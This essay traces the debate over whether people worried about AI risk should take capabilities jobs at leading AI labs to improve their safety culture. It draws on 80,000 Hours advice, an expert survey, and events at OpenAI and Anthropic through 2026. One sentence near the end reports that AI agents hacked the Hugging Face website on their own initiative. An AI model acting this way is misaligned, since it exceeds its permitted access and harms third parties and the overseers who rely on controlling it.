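# Taking capabilities jobs at leading AI labs in order to shape their safety culture

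## How the idea arose in career advice, 2016 to 2019

Since about 2016, people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have debated whether to take ordinary technical jobs at the companies building it. At first they had three employers in mind: DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company; Google Brain, a deep-learning group inside Google itself; and OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit. They hoped that an employee who shared their concern would learn the trade, gain standing and make the company more careful, but feared that the employee would speed up a dangerous technology or adopt the company's views.

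The debate grew up within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their time and money. Its best-known source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Arguments about AI from 80,000 Hours and others in the movement prompted many career changes and millions of dollars of philanthropic spending, according to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview page from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Garfinkel was a researcher.

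Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. Safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research (getting a system to do what people intend), security, and risk policy. A capabilities role is a job at an AI lab, outside any safety team, that consists mainly of capabilities work. A leading lab is a company at the front of general AI development, and capabilities work is much of what it does. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a US House of Representatives hearing that much of the lab's research was about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities.

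The case for taking such a role combines three claims, and a person can believe one without the others. The first is that a capabilities role is a good place to build career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials, savings and character that let someone do more good later. The second is that you can then move into safety work, at the same lab or elsewhere. The third is that your presence improves the lab's safety culture even if you never join a safety team. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with speed or profit. Anyone can check the first two claims against actual careers. The third is much harder to check, because nobody can observe what the lab would have been like without you. If you plan to stay in capabilities work permanently, the case also depends mostly on this third claim.

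### One sentence in a problem profile

Early advice from 80,000 Hours focused on research and did not include the idea of shaping a lab's safety culture. *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) lists industry as one of three settings for research on AI risk, alongside academia and non-profits, and the technology industry as a fallback for people who leave the field. The organisation's April 2016 announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, also emphasises research, describing the main opportunity as work in philosophy, computer science and mathematics to keep an AI's goals in line with human intentions.

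The culture claim appeared a year later, in a single sentence of *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017). Robert Wiblin, the organisation's director of research, presented AI risk as one of the most pressing issues of the time. He counted fewer than 100 people in the world working directly on the problem and about $9 million of spending in 2017, against more than 100 times as much spent on speeding up machine intelligence. He mostly advised readers to go into technical research, strategy and policy, or the support jobs that research groups need. Under the heading of advocacy, he added that a reader might join an organisation whose work touched on AI, such as Google or the US military, "rise up the ranks" and use the position to make colleagues care about safety.

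He gave no argument for this and no example of anyone who had done it. He cautioned that people outside research, strategy and policy would probably have only a fraction of their time for such work, and that clumsy advocacy could make the whole issue look less credible. The passage addresses people with good social skills, not machine-learning engineers in particular. Yet in the same profile Wiblin listed ten organisations, "all of which would be good places to work", including DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. He pointed to their vacancies without separating safety jobs from the rest, so a reader in 2017 could easily have concluded that any job at DeepMind would be suitable.

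Brundage, in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, supplied something closer to a mechanism. Miles Brundage, who then studied AI policy at Oxford, wrote the guide for 80,000 Hours in 2017. The higher you stand in a government or a major AI company, he reasoned, the likelier you are to be deciding policy when the technology matures. He also thought a strategy job at a firm like Google would be very useful preparation for AI policy, even if it had nothing to do with AI at the start. The influence he describes comes with rank, though, and this is little help to a junior engineer who wants to know whether caring about safety at the next desk makes any difference. About particular employers Brundage is stricter than Wiblin: he confidently recommends only safety, ethics, policy and security roles at DeepMind, and a similar set at OpenAI. (80,000 Hours has edited the guide since 2017, so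 the stricter wording may be newer than the rest.)

### A funder buys a seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, backed the same idea on a much larger scale by recommending $30 million for OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art. It said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and above all from having a role in how OpenAI approached safety.

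The reasoning was roughly that a few industrial labs were aiming explicitly at transformative AI and employed top researchers. Safety researchers would need such labs to work in, and would gain legitimacy from them. If transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on risk, so a funder should want to be close to OpenAI. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

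This is the culture claim with a vote and an agenda, which an engineer lacks. Open Philanthropy also wrote down in advance that it would judge the partnership by whether it had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk. Career advisers set no such test for the engineers they advised. The foundation also disclosed some awkward ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who both later left the lab, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

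Objections came within weeks. Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* presented a dilemma. If OpenAI's research does lead towards superintelligence, a credible rival gives DeepMind a reason to hurry, hurried teams skip precautions, and published results help more competitors join in. If the research leads nowhere near superintelligence, which he thought more likely, OpenAI draws money, talent and Karnofsky's attention away from groups working on the long-run problem. The point about hurrying is an early version of the worry about acceleration, which is that bringing forward the arrival of very powerful AI leaves less time to reduce its risks. Hoffman did not doubt that many people at OpenAI cared about safety, but he could not see how their concern and the lab's capabilities work made sense in the same organisation.

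The readers who replied to Hoffman argued about insiders at more length than Wiblin had. Jeffrey Ladish gave probably the best defence of the culture claim from those years. He argued that AI researchers respect people who advance the field, so safety ideas gain credibility when they come from an organisation that does, and that groups outside the labs cannot supply this credibility. Another commenter thought that safety-minded staff, and now Karnofsky, had already turned OpenAI away from its founding commitment to openness, which survived only as a background value. The commenter's evidence was what people close to the matter had told them, and a reply pointed out that Elon Musk, one of the founders, was still calling in public for AI to be "democratised". Hoffman gave little weight to "winks by insiders" compared with institutional incentives.

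Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also replied, speaking for himself. He thought that another well-intentioned lab might improve coordination as easily as harm it, and that OpenAI's openness had a fairly small effect on alignment either way. He agreed that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at that point. Andrew Schreiber, another reader, argued that the race was already under way regardless of OpenAI, because the victories of DeepMind's Go program had done far more to stir up governments and companies in Asia.

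Sarah Constantin's objection bears most directly on careers. In her comments on Hoffman's essay, she warned of a "dangerously seductive meme" that safety is basically ordinary machine learning, so a person can move between the two "with no cost to career capital". She thought ambitious people had every reason to want this to be true. She also expected the core of the safety problem to need new fields of mathematics or computer science, for which a machine-learning career would be poor preparation. But by late 2018 the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were advertising for people who could implement machine-learning algorithms, which counted against her view of the preparation needed. Her point about motive still holds, as does her point about the grant, that a funder who pays for influence will find it hard to account for the results because the influence happens "behind closed doors".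 An employee who hopes to change a lab by talking to colleagues has the same difficulty.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, then asked what OpenAI gained from the arrangement if it did not much need the money, and answered "mutual validation". By taking the seat, Open Philanthropy vouched for OpenAI as a safety venture. Safety-minded employees can lend a lab credibility in the same way, whether or not they change anything there.

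### Standing nearby

In 2018, Rob Bensinger posted an objection from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, with Critch's permission, as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Critch feared that safety-minded recruits would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was "relevant to safety". Departments would then fill up with concerned people, and everyone would take comfort from their concern, while hardly anyone did safety research. He was less worried that recruits would marginally advance capabilities, or that they would fail to change the company and lose heart.

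Critch wrote that he had seen this elsewhere. Some environmentalists who care about climate change study the roots of an arbitrary species of tree and tell themselves they are working on climate change. When asked how the research will help, they list a series of things that might happen. Critch contrasted them with scientists who had estimated their chances of finding a bacterium that could remove carbon from the air. This resembles value drift, a gradual change in a person's views or priorities that they would not have endorsed at the start, except that here the person still cares about the problem but their work is no longer connected to it. Critch also argued that believing a good person makes a dangerous technology safer by being near it encourages people to found competing labs so that they can be present there too. His evidence comes from other fields, and he gave no case from an AI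 lab.

Critch aimed all this at people who give advice, and did not want to discourage individuals who were considering capabilities research. He told them to enter a good graduate school, learn whatever would help them understand safety, avoid calling their early papers a contribution, and turn to safety research once they could contribute. So he accepted the claims about career capital and transfer, at least for junior people. He rejected the claim about culture: "Just standing nearby doesn't actually help unless you're doing technical safety research."

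The first reader to reply doubted that the two kinds of work can be separated so cleanly. Getting systems to learn from less data could improve safety, even though it looks like pure capabilities work. If a system needs many examples to learn human values, developers in a race will be tempted to skimp on collecting them. If this is right, some capabilities roles are in effect safety work. The argument is also very close to the reasoning Critch distrusted, in which X might help with Y and Y might help with Z, so anyone who relies on it to justify their own job ought to be able to say how likely each step is.

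### The question put to two engineers

*Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, dealt with careers in safety research. 80,000 Hours then addressed the idea directly in November 2018 with *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a long interview with two engineers from the labs. Daniel Ziegler had been on OpenAI's safety team for about four months. Catherine Olsson had left OpenAI for Google Brain, where she worked on why small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a classifier.

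Wiblin began by asking whether research scientists shape a lab's culture more than engineers do, a question he had heard others discuss. Ziegler thought they mostly did not. He felt colleagues listened to him and believed staff with no say in decisions could still help keep an organisation on course "just by being there and talking to people". Olsson distinguished two ways a lab can go about "taking safety seriously". It can choose research that makes systems more robust or easier to inspect, and it can consider how its products will affect people. She said even a software engineer in Google's cloud business could help with the second by contributing to the procedures for deciding what to build and release.

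Wiblin then asked whether there was much value in someone doing capabilities work at an important organisation if they belong to no safety team and have little influence over deployment, but think safety deserves more weight relative to "just speeding things up".

Ziegler repeated that the more people in an organisation think about these issues, the better. He said that people throughout OpenAI respected its safety team, probably in part because it did "legitimate-seeming ML research". Sympathetic colleagues outside a safety team could also help it gain respect, especially at an organisation where safety staff had less standing than everyone else. But he said it seemed "significantly more valuable to actually be working on stuff directly".

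Olsson said more bluntly that anyone who wants to do good needs a plan for how it will happen, and that "abstractly caring about something is not an impact plan". She described two plans that would count. You could join a project with no obvious bearing on safety because it offered better mentorship, and use the experience later. Or you could rise within the organisation and steer how it makes decisions, provided you knew something about which decision-making structures turn out well or badly. If you became an expert in what makes organisations act safely "and then put yourself in a position of power, that sounds fantastic", she said. Without the expertise and the position, she thought "simply standing nearby and caring" would have no particular effect. That phrase closely resembles one of Critch's, and Wiblin and Harris listed his advice among the works discussed in the episode.

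The two answers differ more than they seem to. The colleague Ziegler described would plausibly raise the safety team's standing a little, though by his own account OpenAI needed this less than other places might. The expert Olsson described could matter a great deal, but very few machine-learning engineers have that expertise, and a capabilities role doesn't teach it. Neither of them mentioned acceleration in this exchange.

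They had touched earlier on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you had declined the job. Ziegler thought that if OpenAI had not hired him, its safety team would have had one engineer fewer for at least half a year. People in capabilities roles were probably easier to replace. In *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), an 80,000 Hours guide accompanying the episode, Olsson noted that research engineering jobs unrelated to safety were likely to be more competitive than those on safety teams. When many good applicants want a job, the person hired speeds up development only a little, because the runner-up would have built much the same thing. For the same reason, their technical work does little good, so the case for taking the job has to rest on what it teaches them or how they change the people around them.

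Olsson's guide suggested that readers who could not get a safety role straight away might look for a job that gave them relevant experience "and transition to a safety position later". It also mentioned the one-year residencies at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft. It did not discuss changing a lab's culture. The guide's main example weakens even the argument for gaining experience first, because Ziegler did not take a capabilities job, and a year or two in one would have been a slower route for someone like him. Already a strong programmer, he spent about six full-time weeks with a housemate reading 20 to 30 papers and implementing a handful of algorithms, and then interviewed successfully for the safety team.

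Engineers exchanging job advice that autumn ranked the options similarly. They put safety teams first and thought general work at OpenAI, DeepMind or Google Brain might be good for building a career or gaining influence inside the company, though they admitted that this impression rested on little research. Olsson had more definite evidence. She kept meeting fairly junior researchers who worried about the long term and worked on relevant problems such as robustness, interpretability or learning from human preferences, even though they weren't on a safety team. She concluded that anyone who could get hired anywhere in Brain or DeepMind could probably find a suitable mentor and start on something useful. She was relying on people she happened to meet, and those who had drifted into ordinary capabilities work would have been harder to notice. Still, her account was evidence from inside the labs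 that people could move into safety-relevant work. The advisers had no comparable evidence that people in capabilities jobs could shape a lab's safety culture, and their survey of outside experts on the question, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, which drew 11 replies, was still some years away.

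## The arguments for and against, as experts put them in 2022 and 2023

On 30 April 2022 Oliver Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong, asked readers of the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, not to work in capabilities research. He objected most to labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind that were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He was commenting on *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs* (Becker, 2022), which listed 115 vacancies. Habryka knew the argument that employees could make these labs safer, but he had "only heard negative things" about people in non-safety jobs who had tried, and he doubted that anyone could change such an organisation "from a ground-level engineering role".

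His evidence was hearsay and he named nobody, but it concerned people who had tried, and neither Wiblin nor Brundage had offered evidence of that kind in 2017. A day earlier in the same discussion, Niel Bowerman, who led the 80,000 Hours job board, had written that the board listed some capabilities roles mainly for career capital, so that people could later contribute more directly to making AI go well. He did not claim that people in these roles would improve the lab in the meantime. Another reader, michaelchen, asked how anyone would turn a company towards safety, and nobody in the thread answered.

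### Eleven answers

Later that year 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. It chose the people it thought best informed, and knew that they held a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers almost unedited, with numbers in place of names. A Portuguese translation, *Conselhos anônimos* (Hilton, 2022), gives the publication date as October 2022 and the author as Benjamin Hilton, who worked at 80,000 Hours.

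The answers are good evidence of which arguments informed people found persuasive, but poor evidence of how common each view was, because 80,000 Hours sought out disagreement and half the people it asked did not reply. Anonymity probably made it easier to criticise an employer or a friend, but it also prevents readers from knowing which respondents worked for a lab.

Expert 3 considered the possibility of influencing capabilities researchers from within, but thought the acceleration of capabilities mattered far more. In Expert 3's view, capabilities were outpacing alignment, and if AGI arrived before anyone knew how to direct it, the most mistakenly optimistic team would release something catastrophic. A common reply is that alignment research will become much easier once there is an AGI to study. Expert 3 used invented numbers to show that lost time can matter even if this is true. Suppose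 a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI and 10 years with one, and humanity has only five years between inventing AGI and disaster. Those five years are enough to solve half the problem. The other half takes ten years of work before AGI, and each year that AGI comes early is taken out of those ten.

Expert 3 also argued that if all the conscientious people refused to do capabilities work until alignment looked more promising, their refusal would influence the field's culture too, and that each person who joins a lab weakens the effect. Expert 3 gave no example of such a refusal working, and the respondents who favoured joining gave none of persuasion from inside working.

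Two others leaned the same way for somewhat different reasons. Expert 9 thought any slowdown in capabilities was valuable, and that a talented person who chose safety over capabilities both slowed capabilities and used the extra time to work on safety. Expert 9 also thought a person's team mattered more than their company, so alignment work at a much-criticised lab was probably helpful, while capabilities work at a lab that talked a lot about safety was probably harmful. Expert 5 saw no plan for surviving AGI, but objected mainly to publishing advances, releasing models and showing off results that draw more people into the field. Those objections did not rule out an AI job at a company that stayed behind the frontier and kept its research private.

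On the other side, Expert 8 thought much of the benefit of safety researchers came from their influence on norms in machine learning and in their own organisations, rather than from their research. People outside safety teams will eventually have to understand and apply safety findings, so it helps if some of them already understand the problem. This is a real reason to want people concerned about safety in capabilities roles. But Expert 8 was describing people who become prominent in their fields or hold important positions, so we can infer little from this about what a new engineer could do.

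Expert 10 was thinking of ordinary employees, and called them part of an organisation's "conscience". The expert said they should spend at least 95% of their working time on doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer, and use the rest to ask about the company's decisions and speak up when something troubles them. In a 40-hour week, that leaves at most two hours. In a capabilities role, the remaining hours go into making AI more powerful. The better employees do the work that earns them a hearing, the more they speed up the development they are worried about.

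Expert 4 thought the answer depended on seniority. Concerned staff could help build the will to address safety inside a lab, but faster progress would leave them less time to rise to influential positions. Knowing nothing else about a person, Expert 4 would favour taking a capabilities role to learn, provided the person guarded against value drift. Expert 4 would favour taking one to lobby for work on AI risk only if the role was very senior, and would advise against it if the role was junior. Catherine Olsson had said much the same on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2018.

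Expert 11 thought it mattered most whether the first two to five major labs to develop transformative AI could deal with one another and the public in good faith, well enough to agree on norms and stop reckless newcomers. In this expert's view, a capabilities job was probably worthwhile if you could, without deception, lower by 1% one lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it after getting transformative AI first. A contribution of 0.1% might be too small to justify the work, and 10% would be more than enough. It is hard to see how anyone could measure a 1% change in such an estimate. Expert 11 partly anticipated this problem and advised people who couldn't judge such social situations to stay out of capabilities research.

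### Which work brings AGI closer

Some of the disagreement came from treating capabilities work as one thing. Expert 6 thought the label was a poor guide to whether a project was harmful, and distinguished work on the bottlenecks to AGI from other capabilities work. The main example was making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, through better architectures, training methods or hardware. By contrast, getting an existing language model to follow instructions makes it more useful without adding much to its understanding, and may well reduce risk. Expert 2 similarly thought a full solution to alignment would have to include some research that also advances capabilities.

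Expert 6 advised avoiding bottleneck work, even if it was good for your career, unless it clearly benefited alignment or you could limit the damage, for instance by controlling who learned of the results. Expert 6 thought students needn't worry, since few of their projects end up mattering much. Expert 1 also warned that some senior jobs outside research, such as raising money for a lab or generating excitement about its results, can speed up the whole field while teaching little that is useful for safety.

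This makes it easier to choose a job, but it probably weakens the argument that the job would bring influence. The people with the most say in a lab's technical decisions are likely to be those working on its bottlenecks, so the less harmful capabilities roles may also be less influential. The roles can also be hard to tell apart from outside. The forum post *Will working here advance AGI?* asked for help on behalf of developers who didn't want to accelerate AGI but couldn't work out which companies to avoid.

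### How much one person adds

Expert 8 was the only respondent to put a number on how much one more researcher adds. Around 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by 1/6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, a year's work by one extra person would bring AGI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half.

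Now suppose, as an illustration, that the same person supplies 1/300 of the progress at the frontier. Then 8,760 hours divided by 300 is about 29 hours, roughly 20 times as much. The person and the job could be identical in both calculations, and the results differ only because the denominators do.

The conference is a doubtful denominator for someone at a leading lab. Its authors work on many different problems, and Expert 6 thought most academic machine learning didn't address the bottlenecks to AGI. For an engineer who helps train a lab's largest models, the relevant group is the much smaller one doing similar work. Someone whose work has little to do with those models might add less than 1/6,000.

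An average also hides large differences between people. Expert 9 thought AI had an "extreme concentration of talent", with top researchers and engineers each responsible for a large amount of progress. If so, Expert 8's figure is too high for most people and far too low for a few. Expert 11 imagined someone having an insight that brought AGI forward by six months. That is 4,380 hours, about 3,000 times Expert 8's hour and a half. Even a 1 in 3,000 chance of such an insight each year would therefore about double the expected acceleration. Expert 11 noted that the employee could decide not to tell the lab, which would give some protection until somebody else had the same idea.

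Expert 8 said the argument from small numbers did not apply to big actors such as labs and funders. A careers organisation falls between these and an individual. If its advice puts 30 extra people into capabilities roles, each year of their work brings AGI forward by nearly two days on the first calculation and more than five weeks on the second.

Even if everyone agreed on the number of hours, you couldn't weigh those hours against the better safety work that a job's career capital would allow later without some view of how much harm an hour does. Expert 1 thought that on a wide range of views an early-career person's learning probably did more good than their work did harm, but said this would probably change if a month's progress in capabilities did much more harm than a month's progress in alignment did good.

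A crude way to measure the harm of losing an hour is to count the safety research that would have been done in it. Suppose 600 people do such research. With Expert 8's denominator of 6,000, a year in a capabilities role loses 600/6,000 of a researcher-year, or about five weeks. If the person supplies 1/300 of frontier progress, the loss is two researcher-years. Someone who spent two years at a lab before moving into safety would have to make up about ten weeks in the first case and four years in the second, by being a better safety researcher than they would have been without the lab job. Only the ten weeks seems easy to make up. People who never move into safety make up none of the loss this way, and none of the experts said how common that was.

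Several experts disagreed about how much harm it does to speed up AI progress. Expert 3 thought extra researchers couldn't make up for lost years, because some problems need a long sequence of steps. Expert 8 thought losing time now mattered little compared with being better prepared when the critical period came. An hour's acceleration could even be harmless or beneficial. Expert 4 noted that if AGI came sooner, fewer organisations might be building it at the crucial moment. Expert 6 suggested that heavy spending on large models now would leave less room for a sudden surge later, which would give people longer to study systems close to AGI. Two people who disagree about the harm of acceleration could agree on every fact about a particular job and still reach opposite conclusions about taking it.

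### If someone else would take the job

Replaceability seems to solve this problem, because it reduces your own effect on the pace of progress. If the next candidate would have achieved 90% as much as you, your effect in the illustration falls from 29 hours to about three.

People who make this argument can add that it matters who takes the job. In a forum debate, *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, one contributor said that since capabilities teams exist, it was better to staff them with engineers who worry about safety than with engineers who don't. The combination is attractive because you add almost nothing to the lab's speed and something to its safety culture. However, that contribution is only the difference between you and the person you displaced, who might have cared about safety too.

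In the August 2024 text of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours thought the replaceability argument, that someone else would do the job anyway, was fairly weak. Hiring is imperfect, but a lab that offers you the job has probably judged that you would do it better than the next person, and if the work is harmful, doing it better is worse. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talented people, in which case an extra recruit increases the total amount of work done. The runner-up may well take a job at another lab, so most of the work they would have done still gets done. 80,000 Hours also argued that if you believe the work is harmful, common sense gives you a strong moral reason not to do it yourself, even if somebody else would.

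The point about scarcity seems the most important. Outsiders can't easily tell how good the next candidate was, but a company that keeps raising pay and is still hiring as fast as it can probably isn't turning away many equally good people. The replaceability argument is more plausible for a junior post with hundreds of capable applicants than for the rare specialists Expert 9 was worried about.

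### Changed by the job

People who join a lab hoping to change its culture assume that colleagues influence one another, which means the lab can also change them. Expert 4's main advice was not to underestimate this. The expert wrote that it would not be surprising to hear of someone who went to OpenAI or DeepMind for the skills, made friends among the researchers, came to admire the systems, and ended up saying that AI risk was overblown. This person might never have heard an argument for that conclusion that would have convinced them at the start.

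Expert 1 similarly reported from experience that people at capabilities labs tended to believe, or come to believe, that alignment would be fairly easy. The expert guessed that wishful reasoning and social conformity explained much of this. Expert 1's is the only first-hand report in the survey of people's views shifting at a lab, and they shifted towards the lab's outlook. It could also be that optimists are more willing to join a lab, or that some staff learned something true from working closely with the models.

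As a precaution, Expert 4 wanted anyone in a capabilities role to keep friends who worried about AI risk and keep reading new work about it. Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers who spent part of their careers inside the labs and part outside, and warned that people in comfortable jobs with regular promotions may never get round to safety. Expert 10 advised people to avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make it hard to leave. These precautions seem sensible, though a person whose views are drifting may stop seeing the need for them.

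### The career review of June 2023

80,000 Hours based its June 2023 review of careers at leading labs partly on the survey and a second one. Its overall recommendation was "it's complicated", since it thought a lab job might be the best option for some readers but might do serious harm for others. In discussing non-safety roles, it concluded that broadly advancing capabilities was "probably harmful", but that many particular capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and might do some good. It thought that what people learned early in their careers would usually matter more than the direct effects of their work.

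The culture claim was a modest part of the review, which said an employee might help make a lab more sensitive to risk but probably couldn't influence many specific decisions without being very senior or likely to become so. 80,000 Hours repeated Expert 10's advice that employees should be part of the organisation's conscience while spending almost all their time doing their actual jobs. It added that employees could organise internal complaints, blow the whistle or resign if they saw something really harmful. It also warned that people who argue badly for caution may convince their colleagues that the case for it is weak.

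The review told readers to avoid certain jobs unless they felt "awesome" about the lab being a force for good. These included making the training of very large models more efficient, as well as marketing, commercialisation and fundraising. It said people unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure should probably not work at a lab at all. 80,000 Hours was unsure how capabilities jobs fitted its guidance on whether it is ever acceptable to take a harmful job to do more good. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend them, but said it could easily change its mind.

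A reader on the EA Forum noticed that the 80,000 Hours review avoided the question of where to work. 80,000 Hours had said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to take existential risk more seriously than other labs, but it declined to recommend or rank them. The reader, who was thinking of an engineer considering capabilities work, urged it to be more opinionated. 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view but agreed that one would be useful. This was a serious gap, because its advice about the jobs that would most accelerate AI progress depended on whether the lab was a force for good, and applicants had to judge that for themselves.

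Another reader thought the review might as well have asked whether to work at a leading oil company, including in its non-renewables jobs. 80,000 Hours replied that the comparison failed because a careful leading lab, unlike an oil company, had a good chance of greatly reducing the danger. The reader answered that the labs should first have to show this was possible, since the kind of AI they were building looked fundamentally uncontrollable.

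## What staff have and have not changed at the labs, 2021 to 2026

Some of the best-placed insiders in the field had given up on changing OpenAI before 80,000 Hours published its review. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, had overseen GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made the lab famous. He and several senior colleagues left in 2021 to form Anthropic. The Associated Press noted in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Anthropic has since presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading labs.

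The group was in a much stronger position to reform the lab than a new engineer would be. They met Expert 4's condition of seniority, they had built the lab's most important systems, and Karnofsky, who had by then married Daniela Amodei, sat on the board. Even so, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

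Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a lab with a different character. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks it inadequate. Their departure also added a competitor at the frontier, much as Hoffman had feared when OpenAI was the newcomer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that a lab has more influence over its rivals when it leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy. Checking that would require knowing how OpenAI would have developed if Anthropic's founders had stayed, and how much later rival labs would have built comparable models.

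### Seven hundred signatures

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and its job was to put the non-profit's mission ahead of profit. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who made the decision, had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. The dismissal tested Open Philanthropy's hope that a board seat would give it a say in how OpenAI approached safety.

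More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was credible. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors had lost their seats.

Safety staff sided with the other employees. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's main alignment team, publicly called on the board to resign. The directors had told staff almost nothing about their reasons, and a pending sale of employee shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, depended on the company's survival. Some people probably also signed because everyone around them had. The staff's opposition to the board therefore doesn't show that they cared little about AI risk.

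Still, the case fits poorly with the claim that people can improve a lab's safety culture by working there. Staff had more power than the board, but the one time nearly all of them used it together, they used it against the board, which was responsible for oversight. An engineer who had joined to make OpenAI more careful had little individual influence, with only one of 700 signatures.

### The missing compute

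Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, spread over four years. That amount was fixed, so it would be a shrinking share of the company's fast-growing total. Still, safety researchers had a public commitment to hold their employer to, and two senior leaders to press for it.

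Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never provided the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other groups. About two weeks later, OpenAI created a board committee on safety and security, and Leike joined Anthropic.

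Leike's statement is the most direct testimony about a leading lab's safety culture from anyone that senior. It gives one side of a dispute, though the report about compute supports him. The resignations may have prompted the new committee, but they did not get the team its compute.

Staff had a clearer success the same month, over OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreements even forbade people to acknowledge that the agreements existed, as 80,000 Hours noted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign when he left, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox's publication of the terms caused a public outcry, and within days OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements.

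Kokotajlo and the reporters got a definite change of policy within days, which is more than most internal campaigns achieve. But the change covered what former employees may say and did not affect the company's decisions about training and releasing models. It also depended on someone who was leaving and was willing to lose a fortune.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety staff have had more success with work their employers could use. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike, Paul Christiano and Amodei, showed that an AI system could learn a task from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. OpenAI later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions, and the rest of the industry adopted it. The method worked, so the researchers needed no other leverage. The method also made the models far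 easier to sell, and 80,000 Hours thinks it has arguably sped up the field.

The other main success is that three leading labs adopted policies for managing dangerous capabilities. In September 2023 Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and committed the company not to train or release models beyond each level without matching safeguards. OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. 80,000 Hours judged that Anthropic's policy seemed to have influenced both.

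Employees wrote these documents, but that doesn't explain why their companies wanted them. Amodei suggests that competition for recruits is much of the reason. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He has an obvious stake in this account and names no practice that spread this way. But if he is right, less careful labs change when candidates decline their offers and explain why, and someone who accepts an offer in order to improve the lab gives up that leverage.

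Government pressure fits the dates better. In autumn 2023 Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. DeepMind published its framework four days before a second summit opened in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to have one ready by a third summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and xAI, where safety staff were much less prominent, published theirs around that deadline. The first framework probably owed its existence and form to insiders at Anthropic and the outside researchers who worked with them, but rivalry and government pressure seem to explain most of the spread to other companies.

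Competition can also weaken a framework. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax the requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The staff petition and a resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had, on their own initiative, hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About a week later employees across the industry published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Eventually 1,171 employees signed it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, count 394 signatories from OpenAI.

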